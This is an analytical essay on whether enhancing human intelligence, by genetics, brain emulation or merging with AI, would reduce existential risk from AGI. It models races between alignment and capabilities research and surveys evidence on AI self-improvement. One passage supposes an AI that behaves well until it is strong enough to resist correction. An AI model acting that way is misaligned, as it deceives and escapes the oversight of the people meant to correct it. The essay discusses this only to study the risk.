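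The first try matters because engineers usually learn from failure. If a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, its builders could not study what went wrong and build a better one. People doing capabilities research, which aims only to make AI more powerful, can fail many times and learn from each failure. Benson-Tilsen concludes that capabilities research can rely on experiment, while alignment depends more on foresight and new ideas, which is where greater intelligence should help most.

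He also argues that good outcomes are harder to produce than large ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, building an AI that benefits people takes more understanding than building one that merely has a huge effect. Nobody yet knows how to build the first kind, or how to persuade almost everyone to go a century without building the second, and he argues that progress on both problems is limited by a lack of ideas.

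The argument depends on how much researchers can learn before the critical attempt. If a dangerous system's faults first appear in weaker systems that people can still correct, ordinary researchers might succeed through patient experiment. If a system behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction, experiments on weaker systems could mislead them. Enhancement would favour alignment more clearly in the second case, and people would also need it more.

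Enhanced people could help without working on alignment. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that treaties, regulations and professional rules are hard to design, and that smarter people would be more likely to get them right. Benson-Tilsen adds that smarter leaders of AI projects might stop voluntarily. Most of them do not want everyone to die, and he thinks a more intelligent person would see the danger more vividly, just as someone who has understood exponential growth since childhood can look at the first thousand cases of a pandemic and tell roughly when to start worrying.

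Social pressure might help too. An AI researcher can now dismiss worried critics as less clever or less well informed. That would be harder if a large group of plainly more capable people all said AGI was too dangerous to build. But this assumes they would agree, and if they split, each side would quote the ones who supported it. Benson-Tilsen accepts that very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs that suit them, though he expects this to be harder when a danger seems close and concrete.

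### Enhancement instead of AGI

Benson-Tilsen argues that enhancement would weaken the motive for building AGI, a point most useful in a debate about a worldwide ban. A single company can defend its work by saying that rivals would do it anyway, but it cannot use that defense against a ban that also binds its rivals. The remaining objection is that a ban would deprive people of the cures AGI might find. Benson-Tilsen replies that millions of geniuses could find them without the risk of extinction.

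For a company or government seeking an advantage, however, an enhanced person is a poor substitute for AGI. A program that can do a researcher's job can be copied in minutes and work all night, while a second enhanced researcher takes another 20 years to raise and may choose a different career. Greater wealth could also have the opposite effect, by giving people more money to spend on AI.

Making people smarter would not guarantee that they stay ahead of machines permanently. The intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described requires only that a machine be able to improve its own design, and enhancing people does not raise that threshold. Enhancement could weaken the motive for building AGI and make a ban easier to accept, but it would not prevent anyone from building it.

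### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen also argues that making people more intelligent would probably reduce existential risk, because making them less intelligent would not reduce it and people are unlikely to have exactly the safest level of intelligence now.

He takes the form of this argument from *The Reversal Test* (2006), in which Bostrom and Ord try to detect status quo bias, the tendency to prefer something merely because it is how things are now. They cite a study that offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those other customers, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep the less reliable service.

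The test is to ask someone who thinks that raising some quantity would be bad overall whether lowering it would also be bad. Anyone who thinks both changes would be bad is claiming that the present value is better than the values on either side of it. Very few points on most curves are peaks, so that person should explain why the present value is one. If they have no explanation, it is reasonable to suspect bias.

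Bostrom and Ord consider several reasons that opponents of enhancement might give. People would need to revise schools and tax codes, for example, but only once, while the benefits would continue. Enhancement might bring new dangers, but it might also help people survive pandemics and threats they do not yet understand.

To address the worry about change itself, Bostrom and Ord imagine that a poison enters the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain. Nobody can remove it, so people take a gene therapy that raises their intelligence just enough to cancel the damage. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and everyone is about to become smarter than people were before the accident. They think it would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. If they are right, a higher level of intelligence is better than the original one, and people who oppose reaching it by enhancement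 need a reason other than attachment to the present.

The test works less well when the worry is AI. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that he leaned towards thinking a world with slower economic growth had a better chance of building AI safely. Someone with that view could consistently say that slightly less intelligent people would be safer, because they would take longer to reach AGI. That person would not be claiming that the present level of intelligence is best, so the test would not show that they were biased.

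The danger may also rise and then fall as people become more intelligent. A species that can't build AGI is in no danger from it, and a far more intelligent one might build it safely. The danger is greatest in between, when people can build AGI but can't control it. If the danger is still rising at humanity's current level, losing five IQ points would make people safer and gaining five would make them less safe, though gaining 50 might still be a great improvement. The reversal test gives a reason to doubt that the current level is exactly optimal, but it can't show whether more or less intelligence would be better, or how large a change would keep helping. Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that their test is less conclusive about very large changes, and strong enhancement is one.

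Clarke (2016), a philosopher, argues that Bostrom and Ord missed one way to meet their test's burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought. Benson-Tilsen's second essay contains one possible answer to the test. Laws, schools and customs have adapted to people as they are, and so has whatever ability societies now have to restrain dangerous technology. If people changed suddenly, those institutions might not keep up. The present level of intelligence would then be special, but only until the institutions adapted, so this is a better argument for slow enhancement than for none.

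### How enhancement could make AI more dangerous

The second essay assumes that anyone can use enhancement. Benson-Tilsen thinks that limiting it to people with good intentions would be unfair and largely impractical. Muehlhauser had considered secretly reserving it for alignment researchers and their supporters, but thought this looked very hard. He imagined an exception, a method with a side effect such as a 10 per cent chance of cancer, which perhaps only the most devoted would accept.

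If everyone has access to enhancement, AI companies will be able to hire enhanced people too, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives several reasons why capabilities research might benefit from them more than alignment research. Capabilities research is easier to divide among many people. One group can test a new training method while another improves the data, and their results can often be combined. Alignment research has fewer useful experiments, and progress often means learning that a whole class of solutions cannot work. Each researcher has to absorb those lessons before choosing what to try next, so the work is more sequential and adding people speeds it up less.

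The essay also suggests that alignment depends more on traits that IQ tests measure poorly, such as patience and the humility to look for faults in one's own ideas. If so, raising IQ alone would help alignment less. Capabilities research can use many fairly clever people, whereas alignment mainly needs a few extremely clever ones.

Companies might then draw those few away with high salaries and prestige for work on AI, while the rewards of preventing a disaster are remote and go to everyone. Young people have kept entering the field even though warnings about it are now common, and enhanced children might do the same. Companies could recruit them deliberately. Companies might also hurry to finish AGI before the enhanced children grew up, in case those children took over the field or stopped it.

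Regulators could also fall behind because enhancement may most speed up the work they would find hardest to detect. An inspector can find the data centres, chips and large electricity supplies that the biggest AI projects need, but theoretical work needs little more than ordinary computers and conversation. Benson-Tilsen thinks enhancement would directly speed up theoretical work most, because difficult ideas hold it back more than a lack of money does. Meanwhile, the slow part of regulation is explaining the danger, negotiating and waiting for people to change their minds. Most of those people would already be adults, too old to benefit from the enhancement methods that look most promising.

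Enhancement could also cause political trouble. Countries might quarrel over who was using it, just when they needed to agree about AI. If the first users were mainly people who ignored official disapproval, their children might be more willing than most people to ignore rules about AI. These possibilities are speculative, and Benson-Tilsen says he does not believe everything on his list. He includes such possibilities partly because anyone developing enhancement could try to prevent them.

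Muehlhauser worried more broadly that a powerful method of enhancement would spread widely and speed up the whole economy, including the parts that pay for AI research. He doubted that alignment required people with IQs over 200, and guessed that people with IQs between 130 and 170 could solve it in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right questions and were not racing against anyone. He thought they lacked time and philosophical skill more than intelligence, and he was not confident that philosophical skill keeps improving much beyond an IQ of 140. He called these views quick sketches and said that some of his colleagues, including Yudkowsky, disagreed with parts of them.

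Benson-Tilsen's general reply is that if society reliably turns cleverness into danger, that is the fault to fix, and fixing it is another hard problem that takes brainpower. That may be true, but enhanced people could add to the danger while others were still working out how to stop them. Whether enhancement helps depends on how much it speeds up the fix compared with the dangerous work.

### A race between alignment and AGI

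Suppose that at the present pace alignment needs another 30 years of work and AGI needs 20. AGI arrives ten years too early. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, alignment takes 15 years and AGI takes 10, so AGI still comes first.

Let *a* be the factor by which enhancement speeds up alignment and *c* the factor by which it speeds up AGI. Alignment then takes 30/*a* years and AGI takes 20/*c*, so alignment finishes first only if *a*/*c* is greater than 1.5. Doubling the speed of alignment would be enough if AGI research became only 20 per cent faster, since alignment would take 15 years and AGI 16.7.

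This calculation assumes that the enhanced researchers start today. But both fields would continue at their normal pace while the children grew up, and because AGI has less work left, the required advantage would increase every year.

| Enhanced researchers start in | Alignment work left | AGI work left | Advantage alignment needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 30 years | 20 years | 1.5 times |
| Year 10 | 20 years | 10 years | 2 times |
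| Year 15 | 15 years | 5 years | 3 times |
| Year 18 | 12 years | 2 years | 6 times |

Enhanced people who arrive after year 20 are too late to help alignment research finish before AGI research. Pausing only AGI research would reduce the advantage they need, and a pause of more than ten years would let alignment research finish first without any enhancement.

Enhancement might produce an advantage of 1.5, because raising everyone's intelligence increases the number of extremely clever people by a larger factor than the number of fairly clever ones. If everybody gained 15 IQ points, there would be about seven times as many people with IQs over 130 and 43 times as many over 160. Suppose that AGI research draws on the first group and alignment on the second, and that the share of each group entering the field stays the same. Suppose also that ten times as many researchers make either field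 only about three times as fast, because people get in each other's way and duplicate work. Alignment would then go 6.5 times as fast and AGI 2.6 times. At those speeds from year 0, alignment would take 4.6 years and AGI 7.6, so alignment would be finished three years earlier.

Suppose Benson-Tilsen is right that alignment is harder to divide among researchers, so that ten times as many researchers make alignment only twice as fast but AGI research four times as fast. Alignment then takes 9.7 years and AGI 6.2. AGI also comes first under the first assumption if high salaries cut the share of the cleverest people who choose alignment by two-thirds, though only by about five months.

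All these numbers are invented, including the IQ each field requires. But they illustrate how enhanced people could be well suited to alignment and still lose the race, either because the work is hard to divide among many people or because too few of them choose it.

### When equal speed would still help

If both fields speed up equally and AGI is certain to come first and kill everyone, enhancement only shortens the lives of people alive at the time by ten years. If AGI has some chance of turning out well, an equal speed-up can help, because people would spend fewer years exposed to the world's other dangers.

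Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe unrelated to AI, and that a safe AGI would end that danger. The chance of avoiding such a catastrophe is 90.5 per cent over 20 years (0.995²⁰) and 95.1 per cent over ten. If AGI then has an even chance of turning out well, halving the wait from 20 years to ten raises the overall chance of a good result from 45.2 to 47.6 per cent.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, grows with the time spent exposed to it. A step risk comes from making a particular transition. Making the transition faster does not necessarily reduce the risk, just as running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the chance of stepping on a mine. The creation of superintelligence may be mostly a step risk.

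The gain therefore depends on dangers that would not arrive sooner if technology advanced faster. Bostrom imagines a device that speeds up everything and points out that it would change nothing, since wars and asteroids would arrive sooner along with the discoveries. Enhancement would not affect when asteroids arrive, but it could easily bring new weapons sooner. Bostrom also considered the current level of state risk fairly low. If it were 0.1 per cent a year, the gain in the example would fall from 2.3 percentage points to about half a point, which a small loss elsewhere could cancel. Even at 0.5 per cent, enhancement would bring no net benefit if faster change left governments less prepared and reduced the chance of AGI turning out well from 50 to 47.6 per cent.

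### Differential technological development

Bostrom advises comparing the speeds of different technologies rather than considering the speed of technology in general, which is the idea behind differential technological development. The argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* gives a version in which the technologies that matter most are those that raise or reduce existential risk.

People can influence when an important technology arrives, who builds it and what else exists by then, even if its arrival is inevitable. A common objection is that steering technology is futile because someone will eventually build anything that is possible. Bostrom notes that scientists rarely use this argument to turn down more funding.

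The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the dates. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could protect people from dangerous nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom), but not the reverse. If nanotechnology comes first, people face its risks and then those of superintelligence, rather than those of superintelligence only. This is an argument for getting superintelligence early, but he also thinks building it will become less risky as people work on how to control it, which favours waiting.

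Bostrom applies the same approach to enhancement by considering two things that would matter on the day superintelligence arrives. One is the skill of the people in charge, which enhancement would obviously improve. The other is their progress on the control problem, his name for the problem of keeping a superintelligence from doing harm. That progress would be unchanged if enhancement only squeezed the same work into fewer years, but Bostrom gives two reasons why it might increase. Solving the control problem may depend on exceptional intelligence more than building AI does, because it leaves less room for trial and error. More capable people are also more likely to see that the problem deserves attention.

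He tentatively concludes that enhancement is desirable when considering only the danger from superintelligence. He might conclude the opposite about other dangers. Suppose physicists will eventually discover a weapon that gives every later war a one-in-ten chance of destroying civilisation. People would need time to learn to live in peace, and if intelligence did little to speed up that learning, enhancement would only make the weapon arrive sooner.

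Part of Bostrom's case has weakened since his book appeared in 2014. Much alignment research now consists of experiments on working AI systems, so it involves more trial and error than he expected. Benson-Tilsen thinks such experiments reveal little about true AGI, whose main problems will mostly appear only once it exists. If Benson-Tilsen is right, Bostrom's first reason still holds for the most important part of alignment.

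The argument map also shows why the principle cannot settle the question by itself. It lists the help that enhanced people could give with the control problem as a reason not to slow enhancement, but it also uses the principle as a reason to slow it, because enhancement is itself a route to superintelligence. To apply the principle, a government must know whether a technology is protective on balance, which is easier for some technologies than for others. *Preparing for Launch*, a set of policy proposals from the think tank IFP, uses the idea to argue for AI projects that help defence more than attack. A funder can try to choose such projects one at a time, but nobody can choose what an enhanced child will work on.

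### What very intelligent people do now

The closest thing to a trial of enhanced people is a set of studies that followed gifted children into middle age. In the United States, psychologists gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a test meant for university applicants, and checked decades later what the highest scorers had done. Park, Lubinski and Benbow reported in 2008 on 1,586 people from the top 1 per cent. Even among those with the same level of degree, people with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Makel and colleagues followed 259 people from the top 1 in 10,000 and reported in 2016 that by about age 40, 37 per cent had doctorates, compared with 1 or 2 per cent of American adults, and 9 per cent held patents.

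These results count against the idea that extra intelligence stops mattering above some fairly high level. They do not prove that raising a child's IQ would have the same effect, since the children studied also differed in their families, schools and interests. Most people in even the ablest group did not become researchers with doctorates, so a programme that produced a thousand enhanced adults might add only a few hundred scientists across all fields. The studies also counted discoveries but did not measure whether they made the world safer.

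Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, is worried by how few highly intelligent people are working to reduce it. In a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he assumed that his own IQ was 145 and estimated that about 11 million people were more intelligent than he was. He wrote that almost all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, were not trying to do anything about the danger from AI. Ten years earlier they might never have thought about the subject, but that excuse is now less plausible. Dai concluded that strategic competence, meaning good judgement about what most needs doing, may have surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, enhancement would not give people what they most lack, and it could give them harder problems.

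Another reader pointed out that 11 million was too high, because it applied the average IQ of rich countries to the whole world. Dai's revised figures come to between 6 and 7 million, which hardly affects his point. A more serious fault is that few people of any ability work on AI risk, so the comparison doesn't show whether the very intelligent are more likely to do so than others. If 1,000 people work on it and only 50 of them have IQs over 145, that is one in 120,000 of the 6 million, compared with about one in 8.6 million of everyone else. The very intelligent would then be about 70 times as likely to work on AI risk.

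Dai's point still applies in another form, because the same people may be even more likely to join an AI company. Whether enhancement is protective depends on how many extra people it would add to each side. Benson-Tilsen took the comment seriously. He guessed that enhancement would still be valuable, but that it would also be important to find ways to improve other traits, perhaps through good parenting, and to raise enhanced children in a sane community. Dai does not oppose enhancement either. He had earlier said that his best bet was to pause AI and have genetically enhanced people work on its safety.

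Surveys suggest that smarter people might not all recognise the danger of AI. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, who tend to score well above average on tests of reasoning. The gap may exist because the experts knew more, or because worried people are more likely to become experts on AI risk. In either case, good general reasoning did not lead the superforecasters to share the experts' level of concern.

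Seeing the danger may not be enough to make people stop. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They were still working on AI, though some may have thought that their work made it safer or that leaving would change nothing.

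A better test of Benson-Tilsen's prediction would compare more and less intelligent people within the same profession, which neither survey did. It would not be expensive to give several thousand programmers and mathematicians a reasoning test, ask how dangerous they think AI is, and find out ten years later which had gone into capabilities research and which into alignment. If the highest scorers were no more likely than the rest to choose alignment over capabilities, the case for enhancement as protection would rest almost entirely on how much better they were at alignment work.

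## How each field's results speed up the other

A laboratory can use another field's published results immediately, whereas enhanced people could affect AI only once they had grown up. Geneticists and neuroscientists already rely on AI for some of their work. AI researchers now borrow little from biology, though attempts to copy a whole brain into a computer could change that.

### AI as a tool for genetics and brain science

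To edit genes usefully, researchers need to know which variants have an effect of their own. More than 98 per cent of known human genetic variation lies outside the parts of DNA that code for proteins. A change there may alter a gene's activity or have no effect.

AlphaGenome, a model from Google DeepMind, helps tell these cases apart. It takes a stretch of DNA a million letters long and predicts the results of thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how active each gene would be in a given type of cell. To test a variant, a researcher runs the model with the usual letter and again with the changed one, then compares the predictions. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model matched or beat the best rival in 25 of 26 tests of this kind.

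The model outperforms others, but its accuracy is still limited. For 17,675 variants statistically linked to a change in some gene's activity, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.50. It fell to 0.10 when Avsec and colleagues compared only the size of each effect, not its direction. The model is therefore fairly good at predicting whether a variant turns a gene up or down, but poor at predicting by how much. A commentary, *AlphaGenome*, adds that the model still has difficulty predicting splicing, the way cells cut and rejoin a gene's message, when the result differs between tissues.

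AlphaGenome also does not predict intelligence. Researchers would still have to find out how a change in gene activity affects a growing brain. They have begun to apply the model to variants that regulate genes in neurons, as in *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation*, but this is an early step.

Even an imperfect model could make editing safer by shortening the list of variants to change. In the earlier example, 240 edits with a 0.1 per cent risk each left about 79 per cent of embryos unharmed. If geneticists had to edit three candidates to be sure of changing each right one, they would need 720 edits, and only about 49 per cent of embryos would be unharmed.

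AI has helped make brain mapping cheaper. A complete wiring diagram of a brain requires tracing every neuron through thousands of images. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this cost about $16,500 per neuron for the original map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae. AI now does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes. Faster microscopes also contributed to the 165-fold drop, and the animals differ, so it is hard to tell how much of the saving came from AI.

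Other models design new proteins, which could include better gene editors. Some decode brain signals, as in Casey Harrell's speech implant. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI predicts that AI will speed up Merge Labs' bioengineering, neuroscience and device engineering.

These tools shorten laboratory work, but enhanced children would still have to grow up. If AI cut the development of strong germline enhancement from ten years to two, the first enhanced researchers would turn 20 in 2049 instead of 2057. Even if the method were ready today, they would not turn 20 until 2047. To produce enhanced researchers sooner than that, AI would have to help find a strong treatment for adults.

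### Leaving enhancement to a later AI

Some people would wait for a later AI to find a safe treatment that makes adults more intelligent. A system much better than today's might do decades of biology in a year and find one. On this view, anyone worried about AGI should work on making AI safe now and use AI to develop enhancements afterwards.

Waiting for AI to improve before starting research may delay the results only slightly. Suppose the research would take 15 years at today's pace, but in five years AI will make it go five times as fast. Researchers who start now will have ten years of work left when the AI arrives. With its help, they will do that work in two years and finish in year 7. Researchers who wait until year 5 will need three years and finish in year 8, one year later. If the AI turns out not to help, waiting delays the results by the full five years.

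That calculation assumes the AI is harmless, which advocates of enhancement dispute. Benson-Tilsen wants enhanced people because he thinks present researchers cannot make AGI safe. If the AI that delivers enhancement is itself an AGI, no one can trust it with the job until someone has solved alignment, which is the problem that enhancement was meant to solve.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who wants to wait for a superintelligence, but it has much less force against using weaker systems. AlphaGenome only predicts laboratory measurements, so nobody has to align it the way they would have to align an AGI. The main disagreement is over whether an AI could speed up biology several times over and still be too weak to be dangerous. Many problems in genetics are narrow prediction problems, which suggests that it could. But choosing experiments, interpreting unexpected results and running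 a research programme take more general ability, and a system that can do all that for biology may be able to do the same for AI research.

Even if safe AI tools could do most of the work, they would need data to learn from, and long-term safety studies in animals would still take years. Researchers who want AI's help later therefore have reason to start collecting data and running those studies now. Waiting makes more sense for parents who want cleverer children and have no view about alignment, since they lose only time.

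### Copying a brain into a computer

AI research can also use results from brain science, and this seems most likely to matter for whole brain emulation. An emulated person could count as enhanced, because engineers could run the copy faster than a living brain, or try out changes and undo those that failed. Making an emulation would take four steps.

1. Scan: technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain.
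2. Trace: software follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, where neurons connect. The result is a connectome, or wiring diagram.
3. Model: researchers write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs. They use recordings from living brains to estimate what the wiring alone does not reveal, such as how readily a neuron fires.
4. Run: a computer works out the activity of the whole network. Researchers connect it to a simulated or robotic body and check whether it behaves like the original.

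Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain but not necessarily for the same reasons. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory not in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory itself or report that it had none.

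Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for the roundworm and for several adult fruit flies, and have imaged the whole brains of several zebrafish larvae. Models of the worm reproduce particular behaviours, and models of the fly's brain reproduce the activity of some known circuits. Engineers have run networks that approach the human brain in size, but with greatly simplified neurons. Nobody has yet recorded every impulse from even 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, so modellers have to guess many of the values they need. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

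Mapping the wiring of a human brain is still far too expensive. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, for mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and correcting the traces by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. To bring that down to $10 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall by another factor of 860, which is about five times the factor by which it has fallen since the first worm map. The Allen Institute, a research center in Seattle, thinks human emulation is probably a few decades away.

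Researchers with a map of the brain would still have to model how its neurons work. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen notes that neuroscientists have some grasp of what happens in a neuron within a second but know little about processes that take more than about five seconds. He thinks these slower processes are essential to the kind of thinking that matters, and few people working on emulation study them. An emulation without them might answer a question sensibly but learn nothing from the conversation.

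### A brain-like AI before a faithful copy

Researchers would have to get almost everything important about the brain right to copy a person, but they might need only part of it to build a powerful machine. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, handles much of our learning and reasoning. Its structure is fairly uniform, so a good model of one small patch might apply to much of the rest. The structures beneath it are more involved in motives and emotions. They vary more from place to place and would take more work to model accurately.

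Researchers might discover how people learn before they understand what makes people care about one another. An AI company could then build the learning method into its systems. The result, usually called neuromorphic AI, might have much of a person's ability without a person's values.

Benson-Tilsen avoids brain emulation partly because partial success could be a major advance towards AGI. A mind in a computer could also keep growing, whereas the skull limits the size of an enhanced person's brain. He also worries that if programmers filled the gaps in their knowledge with whatever made the emulation perform well, they could end up with a capable mind that no longer wanted what the original person wanted. He considers genetic methods less risky because they start from a normal human brain and change it.

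In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" for cases where developing one technology strongly tends to lead to another, either because the second is a necessary step towards the first or an obvious next use of the first. He thought it debatable how closely brain emulation and neuromorphic AI were coupled, since engineers might be able to copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. But he thought the data and models from this work had a good chance of producing neuromorphic AI before emulation succeeded.

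The danger would continue even if whole brain emulation succeeded. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon said that emulation may help people build safe AI but is not a stable resting point. People would have to survive the arrival of emulations and later that of a more advanced AI.

Whether work on emulation reduces risk depends on how likely it is to produce neuromorphic AI first, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that AGI without emulation has a 30 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and that emulations carry a 10 per cent risk but would then help to cut the risk from AGI to 15 per cent. The chance of getting through both is 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent, compared with 70 per cent without emulation. But if work on emulation has a 50 per cent chance of producing neuromorphic AI first,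 and that AI has a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster, the overall chance of a good outcome falls to about 63 per cent. On these figures, working on emulation does more harm than good if the chance of getting neuromorphic AI first is above about one in four.

The order of research could also affect the danger from emulations themselves. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Eckersley and Sandberg argue that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because computers would be slower and its effects more gradual. They suggest, less confidently, that scanning brains before fully understanding them might be safer, because there would be more emulations at the start. They also think the danger depends heavily on computer security. Emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could keep control of their processors, but it could destabilise relations between countries if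 computing power were easy to steal.

Twelve years of faster computers have weakened the argument for haste. The suggestion to scan first has held up better. It also bears on coupling, because an AI company can copy little from a wiring diagram that nobody can interpret. But researchers could not get very far without understanding the diagram, because to turn it into a working model they would have to know at least how its neurons behave and change.

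### What AI still takes from brain science

The first artificial neural networks were simplified models of nerve cells, and designers of early image-recognition networks drew on studies of how cats see. More recent progress has come mainly from companies building larger networks, training them on far more text and then training them further by rewarding good answers. The transformer, the design behind most language models, came from work on machine translation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), which summarizes the same project as the longer report by Zanichelli and colleagues, describes modern AI architectures as fundamentally different from brains despite the similar terminology.

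Work on emulation might give AI companies little that they want. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Koene and Sandberg concluded that the neuroscience behind emulation might not speed up AI very much. Their reasoning resembles Bostrom's point that someone could copy a brain without learning how it works.

As a rough illustration, suppose brain science supplies 5 per cent of each year's progress in AI, and a new emulation project adds a tenth to the relevant research. AI would then progress half of one per cent faster, a gain of less than two days a year. If the project also had a one-in-20 chance of uncovering a learning method that brings AGI five years closer, that would bring AGI closer by an expected three months. Nearly all the danger in this example comes from a discovery that has not happened, so the small amount that AI has borrowed from brain science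 lately is only weak evidence of safety. People can still learn many things from far fewer examples than AI systems need, which suggests that AI researchers may still have something to learn from the brain.

The same research might also help alignment. Some safety researchers favour mapping the brain regions behind social instincts because they hope to learn how people come to be kind. Whether that is worth the risk depends on which regions a project studies and what it publishes, so "brain science" is probably too broad for a funder to support or avoid as a whole.

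### Hsu's case for evolving together

Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, thinks enhancement will be much more important to AI than this. In *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, a Nautilus essay from about 2015, he argues that AI may be too difficult for people as they are now. At the time he was advising the Chinese sequencing company BGI, where he had helped found a cognitive genomics laboratory.

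Hsu compared building an intelligent machine to searching an almost infinite space of possible programs. Evolution carried out such a search with trillions of creatures over billions of years. Researchers had got neural networks to recognise images, but largely by trial and error, and could not explain in detail how the networks did it. A researcher might get lucky and find a design beyond their own understanding, but Hsu found it hard to imagine systematic improvement without deeper comprehension, and thought such comprehension might require better minds.

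Genetics would supply more intelligent researchers. Hsu estimated that improving all the variants that affect intelligence could in principle add about 100 standard deviations, for a nominal IQ of over 1,000. These researchers would invent better methods of machine learning, which would extract more from genetic data. That would make it possible to produce still more intelligent people, and the cycle would repeat.

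AI already helps geneticists. AlphaGenome is one example, and Hsu used machine learning to predict traits from DNA. He expected these predictions to improve suddenly within about a decade, once researchers had data on roughly a million genomes. The decade has passed, and the public score that Benson-Tilsen relies on explains just over 12 per cent of the variance in IQ. But studies that use a proper intelligence test still have fewer than a million participants, so Hsu's prediction has not been fully tested.

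Hsu's claim about AI has held up less well. Researchers found that they could improve networks fairly predictably by making them larger and giving them more data and computing power. They did this without a deep theory of how the networks work or help from enhanced people. Hsu could still turn out to be right if present methods stall and only a much better theory can restart progress, which would also leave the most time for enhanced people to arrive.

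Otherwise, the human half of his loop is too slow, because an enhanced child needs more than 20 years to become a researcher. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra 13 months later, and other companies released leading models in between.

If a new leading model appears every six months, 40 will appear in 20 years. If each makes AI research 5 per cent faster than the one before, the research will be going seven times as fast after 40 rounds (1.05⁴⁰). To have the same effect, the first generation of enhanced people would have to make research seven times as fast in a single step.

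Hsu anticipated the objection that machines are easier to change than a species. He replied that genetics was advancing rapidly and that ethics would limit what people could do to human-level machines, since restarting a sentient being is different from restarting an operating system. But ethical limits on experiments with children are at least as strict, and AI companies still replace their models every few months. On this evidence, AI will help geneticists many times before enhanced people can contribute to AI research.

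### How far AI improves itself

The comparison above assumes that each AI model speeds up work on the next. AI companies say this has begun. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Both claims rest on the companies' own measurements, as does Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads.

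AI can write a large share of a project's code without speeding up the project by as much. If programming takes up half of the time on a project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast, because everything else takes as long as before.

People also still have to direct the work and often step in. OpenAI's researchers set the priorities for its research intern. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. This fits the mixed results of the outside check by Kirgis and colleagues.

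For the loop to sustain itself, each improvement would have to lead to another at least as large, without extra work from people. Suppose a new model makes research 10 per cent faster, which leads to a further gain of 5 percentage points, then one of 2.5, and so on. The gains would level off at a total of about 20 points. If each gain were instead at least 10 points, they would continue until something else ran short, which is roughly what I. J. Good meant by an intelligence explosion.

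Nobody has measured that ratio directly, but overall progress is indirect evidence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many AI tests into one index, reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the loop were self-sustaining, the yearly gain should grow, but so far it has been roughly steady. Together with the need for human intervention, this suggests that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. AI may still be helping a good deal, because the remaining problems may be getting harder at the same time.

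That could change well before enhancement has any effect. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On the most optimistic schedule for germline enhancement, the first enhanced children would be born about four years later.

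## Whether joining people to AI would keep people in charge

If AI improves much faster than people can, people might still stay in charge by joining themselves to it. People would then have no separate rival to fear, because the most capable minds would be partly human.

### The case for merging

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted for decades that people will merge with AI. Publishers Weekly's review of his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, quotes his forecast that around 2045 engineers will expand the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, with "layers of virtual neurons" in the cloud. According to the publisher's summary, this will increase intelligence a millionfold. On this account, AI becomes an extension of the brain, and controlling it is no more of a problem than controlling one's own memory.

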